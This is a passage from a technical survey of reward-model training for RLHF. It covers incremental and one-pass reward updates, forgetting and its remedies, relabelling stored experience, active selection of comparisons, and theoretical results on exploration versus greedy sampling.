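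A reward model updated only on new comparisons can forget the old ones, because they no longer affect the loss. The same parameters score every output, so a training step that improves the model's scores for legal contracts can make its scores for summaries less accurate. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured this forgetting by running DPO on comparisons about harmlessness and then on comparisons about helpfulness. The second stage cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers on the harmlessness data from 0.925 to 0.707. With the stages in either order, accuracy on the earlier goal stayed above the neutral baseline, at 61.4% and 55.4%, so the forgetting was partial. Some of it may reflect a real conflict between the two goals, since a more helpful answer to a dangerous question can do more harm. The experiment measured DPO's implicit reward, so a separate reward model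 might behave differently.

The model can also overfit to recent comparisons. Suppose a developer estimates how often people prefer concise answers, and moves the estimate 5% of the way towards each new label. After 10,000 labels, the latest 60 still have 95% of the weight. Smaller steps spread the weight more evenly but make the model slower to learn anything new. If the developer takes many steps on one batch, the model fits the noise in that batch's 64 labels.

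Each update also changes the reward while the policy is training to maximise it. Even a change in the scale of the scores affects the policy. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 between the two beach-date summaries multiplied the policy's odds in favour of the better one by about 3,000. If further training widened the gap to 1.6, the factor would be about 9 million, even though people's preferences had not changed. Asghari and colleagues add a small "affirmative nudge" to the policy's training signal to help keep it stable.

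### One update per comparison

A developer can update an average without the old data. If they know the average of 100 labels and how many labels there were, they can include the next label exactly by moving the average 1/101 of the way towards it. The count shows how much evidence the average is based on. Updating a reward model this way requires a similar count for every direction in which its weights can move.

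*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, bases its update method on this idea. It is the final version of the paper in which Li and colleagues measured κ, the coefficient for how uninformative a comparison can become. Like Zhu and colleagues' analysis, it assumes a linear reward, θ · φ(x, y), in which the features φ stay fixed and only the weights θ change.

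For each comparison, let z be the features of the first output minus those of the second. Let p = σ(θ · z) be the predicted probability that a person picks the first output, and let c be 1 if the person does so and 0 otherwise. The update is

θ_new = θ − η M⁻¹ (p − c) z

M = A + η p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Here η is a step size and zzᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of z. A is the running curvature matrix, which replaces the stored data and starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. After each update, the algorithm recalculates p from the new weights and adds p(1 − p) zzᵀ to A. If the new weights fall outside a preset range, the algorithm moves them to the nearest allowed point.

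Without M⁻¹, this would be an ordinary gradient step. The matrix makes the step small in directions where earlier comparisons gave a lot of information and large where they gave little. Suppose the features are detail and formality, and earlier pairs differed mostly in detail, so that A has 50 on its diagonal for detail, 1 for formality and zeros elsewhere. The model gives two new outputs equal scores, and the person picks the first, which is one unit more detailed and one unit more formal. With η at 1, the weight on detail rises by 0.008 and the weight on formality by 0.40. An ordinary gradient step would have raised both by the same amount.

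The method is a form of online mirror descent, in which each update balances the newest loss against a penalty for moving away from the current weights. A full fit would add up the losses on all past comparisons. Near the current weights, that sum is shaped roughly like a bowl, and A describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. Li and colleagues also replace the newest loss with a quadratic approximation, which gives the update an exact formula. An earlier method used the loss itself, which required solving a small optimisation problem for every comparison.

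Comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little to A, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Accounting for this gives a tighter bound on the error in the weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with √κ, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound for the maximum-likelihood fit grows with κ. At the measured κ of about 172, the new bound is 13 times smaller. Guaranteeing the same error as in the best case, κ = 4, takes 43 times as many comparisons under the new bound and around 1,800 times as many under the earlier one. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that the maximum-likelihood fit is less accurate.

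The difference in computation is clearer. The table shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of comparisons, T, when the model has to be updated after each one.

| Cost | Maximum likelihood, refitted each time | One-pass update |
|---|---|---|
| Time for comparison number t | t log t | Constant |
| Total time | T² log T | T |
| Storage | T | Constant |

The one-pass method saves much less time for a single fit to a fixed dataset, where it reduces the total time from T log T to T.

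The constant memory and time needed for each update can still be large. With the 4,096 features that Li and colleagues used, the matrix A has 16.8 million entries, as many as it takes to store the feature differences for 4,096 comparisons. Updating the inverse of A takes time proportional to the square of the number of features.

### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open language models. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. In one experiment, each method learned from 6,400 comparisons, selected at random or by an active learner.

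| Update | Selection | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama time (s) | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.51 | 4,876 | 67.36 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood | Active | 69.82 | 4,982 | 67.25 | 4,701 |
| One-pass | Random | 68.97 | 1,456 | 66.80 | 1,312 |
| One-pass | Active | 70.43 | 1,489 | 67.11 | 1,325 |

The one-pass method was 3.3 to 3.5 times as fast. With the same selection, its accuracy was up to 0.6 points lower in three cases and 0.6 points higher in the fourth. The reported margins of error are 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

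Updating saves time, but far less than the theory might suggest. Training used 800 batches of eight comparisons. A full refit after each batch would process about 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass. Either the baseline processed far fewer comparisons than that, or other steps took up most of the time.

In another experiment, with 30,000 randomly selected comparisons, the one-pass method learned faster than maximum likelihood and reached higher accuracy. Both used plain gradient descent. The advantage shrank when Li and colleagues added Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. This smaller advantage is more relevant to language models, because Adam and its variants are standard for training them.

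The experiments also left out the running matrix because it would have required too much computing power. The program used only the curvature of the current data, plus a damping term that grew during training and shrank the steps equally in all directions. In the example with detail and formality, this version would raise both weights by the same amount. The tests therefore show that a simpler approximation works about as well as the usual fit, but they don't test the mechanism that the theory relies on to protect old knowledge.

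### When the features change too

The guarantee requires fixed features, and Li and colleagues leave the case of changing features to future work. Developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features with every update. The matrix A then describes features that have since changed. Suppose the 17th feature responded to dates in a summary when the model learned its weight, and later training makes it respond to names. The weight and its entry in A stay the same, but the scores of old summaries change. Recomputing A would require the old comparisons, which the one-pass method has discarded.

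Applying the same mathematics to every parameter isn't practical either, because the matrix for a network with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries.

Li and colleagues tried updating all the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on data that arrived in 20 chunks. This did about as well as maximum likelihood with the same way of selecting answers. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and used another reward model as the judge, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

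### Three ways to limit forgetting

Replay mixes old comparisons into the new training data. Using a random sample of fixed size keeps the computation for each update constant. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) tested replay with access to the whole original dataset. Their simulated robots already had reward models for basic tasks, and each then learned a style from between 20 and 400 new comparisons.

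One robot had to close a drawer, preferably from the right. After plain fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, its reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. A robot trained on those scores might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

Their own remedy, FLoRA, needs no old comparisons. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ of the reward model and learns a small correction:

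W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices here, unrelated to the curvature matrix. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 8,192 in total. B starts at zero, so the corrected model initially gives the same scores as the old one. This technique is called low-rank adaptation and is also common in language models.

The table gives the results with the smaller number of comparisons for each task. Each cell shows the robot's return on the original task, then on the new style, averaged over five runs. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

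| Task (new comparisons) | FLoRA | Replay | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer (200) | 3,576 / −94 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
| Press a button (200) | 1,044 / −13 | 1,035 / −5 | 210 / −22 |
| Press a button behind a wall (200) | 1,134 / −14 | 952 / −7 | 393 / −18 |
| Two-legged walker (50) | 482 / 633 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Running cheetah (20) | 429 / −92 | 294 / −116 | 210 / −56 |
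| Four-legged walker (50) | 166 / 861 | 123 / 860 | 99 / 806 |

There were twelve settings, including the runs with more comparisons. FLoRA preserved the original task better than replay in eleven of them, but replay learned the new style better in seven. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Plain fine-tuning did worse than FLoRA on the original task every time.

Marta and colleagues also tried FLoRA on a real four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side. With FLoRA, the robot succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts, compared with 10% after plain fine-tuning. With SURF, a method that generates extra training data from existing comparisons, it succeeded in 75% of attempts but nearly collided in 40%, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

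All of these tests involve a single change of style. To handle many updates, a developer would have to either keep training one correction, which could lose what it learned from earlier updates, or combine several. Marta and colleagues leave combining corrections to future work and warn that low-rank corrections may not be enough when a model needs large changes.

A third remedy removes the part of an update that conflicts with old data. *HPSv3++* (2026) applies it to a reward model for generated images. At each step, the system computes one gradient, g, on new comparisons and another, g_old, on a batch of old ones. If the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning g · g_old is positive, it uses g unchanged. Otherwise it uses

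g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

For example, if g is (−1, 2) and g_old is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). To a first approximation, a small step along this direction leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. The loss on other old comparisons may still rise, because one batch represents them imperfectly.

The new data consisted of about 191,000 comparisons of images from a recent generator. Some were of how attractive the images were, and others were of how well they followed the prompt. One pass over these data raised accuracy on the new tests from 67.2% to 74.7% for attractiveness and from 67.4% to 79.8% for prompt following. Accuracy on the old test fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

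The model learned a lot and forgot little, but it isn't clear how much of this came from the orthogonal steps. The experiment had no control with plain fine-tuning, and a single pass with a very low learning rate would limit forgetting anyway. The method also needs a batch of old comparisons at every step, so it saves no storage compared with replay.

### Rescoring past experience

Updating the reward model also makes any scores stored by the policy's training system out of date. Robot control algorithms often store past actions with their rewards and train on them many times. After an update, the stored data mixes scores from different versions of the reward model.

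Keeping old scores in memory after an update causes trouble even if the old and new reward models agree on every comparison. Suppose the update raises the reward of every action by 0.1. Comparisons between clips of equal length give the same results as before, since both totals rise by the same amount. But an action the robot tried after the update appears 0.1 better than the same action tried before it.

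PEBBLE, a method for simulated robots that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, solves this by rescoring the whole memory with the new reward model whenever the model changes. This relabelling takes computation but no new human labels or robot movements. Marta and colleagues used PEBBLE to train the policies in their experiments. Human comparisons don't need relabelling because they record choices, not scores.

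Language-model training with PPO mostly avoids outdated scores, because the policy generates new answers for each update and the current reward model scores them. Outdated scores are still a problem when a system trains on a queue of answers that were scored before the reward model changed. The developer can rescore those answers without having the policy generate them again.

### When a full refit is better

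Incremental updating depends on the old model being a good starting point, which isn't always the case. If the developer switches to a new base model, neither the old scalar head nor a low-rank correction will fit its features. The reward model behind *HPSv3++* was moved to a newer base model before it was trained on any of the new data. It then scored 0.7 points higher on the old test, but 7.3 and 5.9 points lower on the two new ones. Developers therefore still need comparisons on current outputs, even with a better base model.

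A change in the labelling rules also calls for a full refit. If new guidance puts brevity ahead of detail, replay keeps training the model on the old rule, and orthogonal steps block the updates that contradict it. With a full refit, the developer can drop or relabel the affected comparisons and keep the rest.

A developer who discovers label errors, such as those of the careless worker in Ziegler and colleagues' project, can delete that worker's labels and refit the model if the comparisons were stored. With only the current weights, the developer can't separate the effect of those labels from everyone else's. New, correct labels will eventually outweigh the bad ones, but a running curvature matrix slows this down because it includes evidence from the bad labels too.

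A developer can also combine the two approaches by updating after every batch and refitting once at the end. With 3,125 batches, this means processing 6,250 batches in total, less than half of the 14,325 needed for refits every 400 batches. The developer has to store the comparisons, but the text of 200,000 pairs takes up only roughly half a gigabyte if each answer is about 215 words long.

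## How does an active learner choose what to ask?

An active learner looks for comparisons that will change its estimates. A comparison can have an unpredictable answer and still change them very little, because people's choices are partly random. The best selection rule depends on whether the labels are meant to produce an accurate reward model, a good policy or a useful set of training pairs.

### Disagreement and noise

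Suppose the learner has an ensemble of reward models. For each of two pairs of summaries, its models predict, on average, a 50% chance that a labeller picks the first summary in the pair.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | All 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Disputed pair | Half 90%, half 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

Every ensemble member gave each option in the toss-up a 50% probability, so the labeller's answer is no reason to weight one member more than another. For the disputed pair, half the ensemble gave the labeller's choice nine times the probability that the other half did. If the learner weighted both halves equally before, it should now give 90% of the weight to the half that predicted better.

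The expected information is

information = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here pₖ is member k's probability that a labeller picks the first output, p̄ is the average over members, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. For the disputed pair, H(p̄) is 1 bit and each H(pₖ) is 0.47 bits, so the difference is 0.53 bits. Subtracting the average entropy removes the noise that would remain even if the learner knew which member was right, and leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

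Variance and expected information usually rank pairs similarly, but they can differ. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 50%, the variance is 0.04, the same as if half predict 70% and half predict 30%. The expected information is 0.15 bits in the first case and 0.12 bits in the second.

Counting votes is a cruder measure than expected information. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, follow Christiano and colleagues in using v(1 − v), where v is the share of ensemble members that favour the first option. If half the members predict a 51% chance that the person prefers that option and half predict 49%, v(1 − v) reaches its maximum of 0.25, although the expected information is only 0.0003 bits.

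### Estimating the uncertainty

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models, but training ten takes ten times as much compute as training one. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble that needs less compute, in which small networks share one frozen language model. They stored the language model's hidden states in advance, and each small network had only a few million parameters, so one GPU was enough even when the frozen model had 140 billion parameters.

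The drawback of sharing the frozen model is that if it gives two outputs nearly the same hidden state, every small network scores them alike. The ensemble then shows no disagreement, even when little is known about which output people prefer.

An epistemic neural network is a reward model with an extra input, Z, that selects one of many versions of the reward. In the system that Asghari and colleagues built, version Z gives

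r(x, y, Z) = r₀(x, y) + f_Z(h) + g_Z(h)

where r₀ is the main reward estimate, h is the hidden state, f_Z is a random network that never changes, and g_Z is a network that learns. On outputs like those in the data, g_Z learns to offset f_Z, so the versions come to agree. On unfamiliar outputs it has had no such training, and the versions still differ. One hundred versions added well under 5% to a model of 9 billion parameters.

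Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random part of the last layer on each pass, and the learner measures how much the score varies across passes. Shin and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement led to better questions than dropout in their simulated control tasks.

A Bayesian last layer treats only the final weights as uncertain. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a closely related measure. With z as the difference between the two outputs' features, the uncertainty is

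u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is essentially the running curvature matrix from Li and colleagues' one-pass update. In the earlier example, that matrix had 50 on its diagonal for detail and 1 for formality. A pair that differs by one unit of detail then has an uncertainty of 0.14, and a pair that differs by one unit of formality has an uncertainty of 1. This method needs no ensemble, but it needs a large matrix and fixed features.

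### Matching the rule to the goal

Suppose the policy has written four outputs for one prompt, and an ensemble has two members with these scores:

| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −2 |

Both members score A and B far above C and D. They disagree about which of the good outputs is better and, more strongly, about which of the bad ones is worse. In the next table, high(y) and low(y) are output y's average score plus and minus one standard deviation.

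| Rule | How it selects y and y′ | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | Maximise the variance of pₖ | C and D |
| Information gain | Maximise H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ) | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draw two members at random and take each one's top output | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | y maximises its low score minus the highest high score among its rivals; y′ is that rival | A and B |
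| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Take one random member's top output and another's bottom output | A or B, with C or D |
| DeltaUCB | Maximise high(y) − low(y′) | A or B, with C or D |

The variance and information rules aim to make the reward model accurate. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about water in food. Among sixteen outputs, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a person's choice between them would show which sentiment they think is right.

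These rules can also use labels on outputs that no good policy would produce. The variance is 0.145 for C and D but 0.053 for A and B, so the largest-variance rule selects C and D, and the labeller has to judge which bad output is worse. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues recognise this weakness in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and prefer double Thompson sampling, which draws two outputs that each have some chance of being the best. If both draws give the same output, the learner draws again, and after a set number of failures it picks the second output at random.

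In the experiments, a small language model wrote 100 candidate outputs per prompt, and a simulated rater compared two of them. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with fewer comparisons than the largest-variance rule. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward estimate r and picks outputs with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The final policy wrote 100 outputs and returned the one with the highest score, so its performance depended on finding the best output.

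Training pairs for DPO have a different purpose, because DPO can learn more from a good output beside a bad one than from two good ones. Melikidze and colleagues designed two selection rules, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling, to find pairs that differ in quality. They tested the rules on outputs from 30 language models, with an AI judge as the labeller, and trained new reward models and DPO policies on the resulting datasets. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

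| Rule | Reward model, on RewardBench 2 | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest uncertainty | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good outputs, but their pairs had too little contrast for DPO. The largest-uncertainty rule worked much better for reward models than for policies. For policies, most of the advantage of the two new rules came from two of the four benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of general chat.

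Large gaps also gave the best reward models, which is surprising. In the four-output example, both members give A at least a 95% chance of beating C or D, so the ensemble would learn almost nothing from the answer. Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairs with a large gap have less noisy labels. The test may also have favored large gaps, because the reward models they scored were new and started without what the ensemble had learned, and because RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can separate a right answer from wrong ones.

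### Planning a whole set of questions

Experimental design, an older branch of statistics, decides how to divide a labelling budget among many possible questions. Let λ_z be the share of labels that goes to the pair with feature difference z, and let

M(λ) = Σ λ_z zzᵀ

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M(λ), which makes the region of plausible reward weights as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀ M(λ)⁻¹ z, so that no pair's reward gap remains very uncertain. Das and colleagues follow similar logic one step at a time. For each prompt, they find the pair with the largest u, then ask about the prompt where that value is highest.

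Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs consider how wide an uncertainty interval is but not where it lies. Suppose the learner estimates one pair's reward gap as 4 ± 2 and another's as 0.1 ± 0.6. The interval for the first pair is wider, but all of it is above zero, so the learner already knows which output people prefer. For the second pair, it doesn't. Zhao and Jun therefore minimise the largest value of

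√(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |θ · z|

where θ holds the true reward weights, which the learner has to estimate as it goes, and H(λ) is M(λ) with each term weighted by p(1 − p). Dividing by the size of the gap gives near-ties priority.

The bound on the number of labels depends on the specific problem rather than the worst case. Its main term matches a theoretical minimum, up to a constant that depends on how large the gaps can be. The proof assumes a linear reward with fixed features and no exact ties.

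This bound is for ordering every pair correctly, which is more than most policies need. If two outputs differ in reward by 0.1, people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time. It would take about 1,500 labels of that pair alone to determine with 95% confidence which output is better, and a policy that chose the wrong one would lose only 0.1 in reward. The extra accuracy matters more when the reward model has to rank many similar outputs.

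### Batches and late labels

Most selection rules score each question as if the model would update before the next one. In practice, people label in parallel, and a learner that picks the 64 highest-scoring questions may pick 64 versions of the same one. Adding up the individual scores for 64 copies of the disputed pair gives 34 bits of information, even though together they offer at most 1 bit, because the only thing to learn is which half of the ensemble is right.

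Melo and colleagues saw this happen on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, where many comparisons share a prompt. When they chose each batch by expected information alone, only about 70% of its prompts were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, instead adds a score for variety and selects the comparison with the highest

information + β × [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

In this formula, β sets the weight on variety, D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all available prompts, and n(x) is the number of selected prompts within D(x)/2 of x. The formula also uses d, the number of features, and ψ, a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. An isolated prompt gets a high score, which falls as the learner selects others near it. The learner only has to update n(x) after each selection, without waiting for labels.

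With this change, nearly every batch consisted of distinct prompts until the supply of about 14,000 began to run out. The method needed a third fewer labels than random selection to reach the same predictive accuracy on the summarisation data. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting model. They warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if the language model spreads them widely across its feature space.

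Asghari and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their learner selects only one pair of outputs per prompt and does not choose the prompts. As a result, the learner cannot skip prompts from which it would learn little more.

Late labels have the same effect as a larger batch. If answers take ten batches to return, a learner with batches of 64 always has about 640 questions outstanding, and its ensemble has learned from none of them. Thompson sampling still varies its choices because it draws ensemble members at random, while a rule that always takes the largest variance keeps choosing similar pairs. A learner with a curvature matrix can do better still. What a comparison adds to the matrix depends on the question and the current weights but not on the answer, so the learner can reduce its uncertainty about similar pairs as soon as it sends a question.

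### Questions that people can answer

Researchers in robotics noticed early that an informative question can be hard for a person to answer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of robot movements and chose the comparison expected to remove the most weight from the set of candidate reward functions. After each answer, they multiplied each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate.

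This measure scores the toss-up and the disputed pair equally, because in both cases the total weight falls by half whichever option the person picks. Bıyık and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that comparing two identical movements maximises the measure, even though the person can only guess. They instead used expected information, which subtracts the noise in people's answers and so favours questions that a person could answer confidently under each of the candidate reward functions.

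Expected information accounts only for difficulty that comes from a small reward gap. Long or technical outputs can also make labellers guess, and a learner that ignores this will overrate those comparisons. If labellers guess on 30% of them, the ensemble's predictions of 90% and 10% should become 78% and 22%, which lowers the expected information from 0.53 bits to 0.24.

Labelling time also matters. If the developer pays by the hour, a question that yields 0.3 bits in one minute is better value than one that yields 0.5 bits in four minutes. The learner could divide the expected information by the expected labelling time, if it can estimate both reasonably well.

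### Choosing from stored data

An active learner can also choose questions from recordings of past behaviour. This suits robots, which then don't have to try anything new or risky to produce a question. Shin and colleagues gave their learner a set of recorded movements and let it pick pairs of short segments for labelling. It then fitted a reward model and trained a policy on the same recordings. In one task, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. From comparisons of these segments, the learner trained a policy that circled the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit.

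Shin and colleagues also found that in many standard benchmarks for learning from stored data, replacing every reward with zero or another constant gave policies about as good as those trained on the true rewards. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a learner chose its questions well, so they selected tasks where the reward mattered and built some new ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement about rewards is the wrong target even with suitable tasks, because some of it concerns behaviour that the best policy would avoid. They train several reward models and, for each one, a value function V, which estimates the total future reward. The learner then selects the two trajectories that maximise

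|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the trajectories and i and j are two of the value functions. If function i values both trajectories 3 points higher than function j does, the result is zero, and a comparison could not show which function is right. If i values one trajectory 3 points higher and the other 2 points lower, the result is 5.

This method gave strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons. It updates the reward models and value functions after every answer, which is practical for ten questions but would take a lot of computation for thousands. Besides choosing questions, the system gives less weight to distant rewards where the value estimates disagree most, to limit overoptimisation.

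### Proofs that exploration is necessary

Several theorems show that a learner can fail if it picks its questions at random. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) model people's preferences as a weighted sum of known features. They prove that randomly drawn pairs are in general not enough to recover the weights efficiently, even if people never make mistakes, but that a learner can recover them efficiently if it chooses the pairs.

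Suppose a person weights detail and formality at either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.7 and 0.3. If one summary in every pair is better on both features, both sets of weights predict the same choices. An active learner can instead offer a pair in which one summary has 0.4 more detail and the other has 0.7 more formality. A person with the first set of weights picks the formal summary, and a person with the second picks the detailed one.

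Noise in people's choices can help a passive learner, because it can estimate the size of the reward gap between two outputs from the share of people who pick each one. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers random pairs, if the pairs vary in every relevant direction.

Das and colleagues prove that a learner that picks its prompts at random can fail in a similar way. Their example has N prompts, each with a better and a worse output. The feature difference between the two outputs is (1, 0) on all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining one. The true reward weights are α × (1/2, √3/2), so the better output's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

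With far fewer labels than prompts, a random learner will probably miss the exception. If every label it collects favours the better output, it fits the weights (α, 0), which predict the right winner on every ordinary prompt but the wrong one on the exception. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes labelling errors rare. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of this failure is at least 98%, and the loss on the exceptional prompt is about 9.2. Their active learner would ask about the exception because its features are unfamiliar. They prove that this learner's worst loss falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

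The theorem concerns the loss on the worst prompt. The random learner's average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009. The result therefore matters most where a rare mistake is serious, as with an unusual medical question, and much less for average chatbot quality.

A learner can also fail because its policy never writes the best output. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO in a problem with only two possible outputs, one of which the initial policy almost never produces. If β, the penalty coefficient for moving away from that policy, is small enough, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for

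½ × exp(1 / (8β))

rounds. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds. Choosing cleverly among sixteen outputs would not help much. If the policy writes the best output once in a million attempts, the chance that it appears among the sixteen is 0.0016%.

Their method, XPO, changes what the policy writes. It adds this term to the DPO loss:

α × Σ log π(ỹᵢ)

Here α sets the strength of exploration, and the ỹᵢ are outputs sampled from the initial policy. Minimising the loss makes these outputs less likely, which shifts probability towards outputs the policy has rarely generated. Under certain conditions, XPO finds a nearly optimal policy even if the initial one rarely produces good outputs.

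XPO's guarantee still requires a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes this to comparing good outputs with much worse ones. Suppose two good outputs differ in reward by 1. Against an output 10 points below the worse of the two, the better one wins 99.998% of the time and the worse one 99.995%. If the opponent is instead as good as the worse one, they win 73% and 50% of the time. Telling the two apart takes roughly 9,000 times as many comparisons with the weaker opponent.

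The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, the learner improves its policy against outputs from a fixed opponent policy, and the improved policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. The exploration bonus increases with the predicted chance of beating the opponent instead of with the predicted reward. With these changes, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the reward range.

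### Proofs that greedy sampling is enough

Other theorems show that a learner can do well without any bonus for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits the reward model to all its data and computes the best policy for that model under the usual penalty. The learner is "greedy" because it treats the fitted model as correct, but its policy still samples outputs at random.

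The proof rests on the penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy π for any reward function satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

where π₀ is the initial policy. No output that the initial policy can write ever becomes impossible, so the learner keeps collecting some evidence about all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss over T rounds, compared with the best penalised policy, then grows only in proportion to log T. Earlier work on related problems had reached similar rates by adding bonuses for uncertainty.

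In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) judges the learner only by the output its reward model ranks highest. By that standard, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues. The reward model can already rank the right answer highest while the policy's exact probabilities are still changing. Kang also proves that when all the comparisons come from the initial policy, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows.

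For these results, Kang assumes that under every reward function the learner considers, one output beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice question but doubtful for summaries, since moving a comma can produce a second summary that people like equally well. Kang defends the assumption as a restriction to differences that people would notice, but then someone has to group near-identical outputs before the theorem applies.

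### Which assumptions decide the question

The theorems for and against exploration are compatible, mainly because they treat the strength of the penalty differently. Wu and colleagues' bound on the total loss contains a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1 this factor is 2.7, and greedy sampling has a strong guarantee. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at β = 0.01 it is so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. Xie and colleagues' example of failure also concerns small β, so both results allow greedy learning to take exponentially long when the penalty is weak.

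The range of rewards matters as much as β. If rewards span 5 points instead of 1, the limit on the probability ratio becomes exp(5/β), which is about 148 when β = 1. Large reward gaps and a weak penalty make exploration more valuable in theory, because the best policy can then differ greatly from the initial one.

These are worst-case bounds, and a real initial policy may often produce good outputs. If 1% of its outputs are excellent, a set of sixteen contains at least one excellent output about 15% of the time, and ordinary sampling will find many over thousands of prompts. A developer can check this before building an exploration method by sampling a few hundred outputs for some typical prompts and having people judge the best ones.

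## How much can online active learning gain over offline retraining?

The largest reported gain is a little over tenfold. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an online active learner needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They also projected a gain of about 1,000-fold at a million comparisons, but nobody has tested this projection. A simulated rater made all the choices in both training and the final evaluation.

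### The 2024 forerunner

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a similar saving in 2024 without changing the language model. Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and they trained only a reward model to choose among them. The reward model was one small network, or an ensemble of ten, on top of Gemini Nano's frozen last layer. More informative comparisons could therefore improve the choice of answer but not the answers themselves.

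The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It predicted about 75% of held-out human choices. Its choices were sampled from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its answers to a repeated question matched only 62% of the time on average, while Stiennon and colleagues' human labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

Each learner requested 32 comparisons at a time and trained on samples from its latest 3,200. Random pair selection needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The largest-variance rule did very well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting poor answers for comparison.

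One prompt shows how the uncertainty estimates helped. The rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, and double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted the wrong winner. But its confidence interval still included the right one, and after 40,000 comparisons its prediction was correct. Boltzmann exploration, which had only a single reward estimate, ended up predicting the wrong winner.

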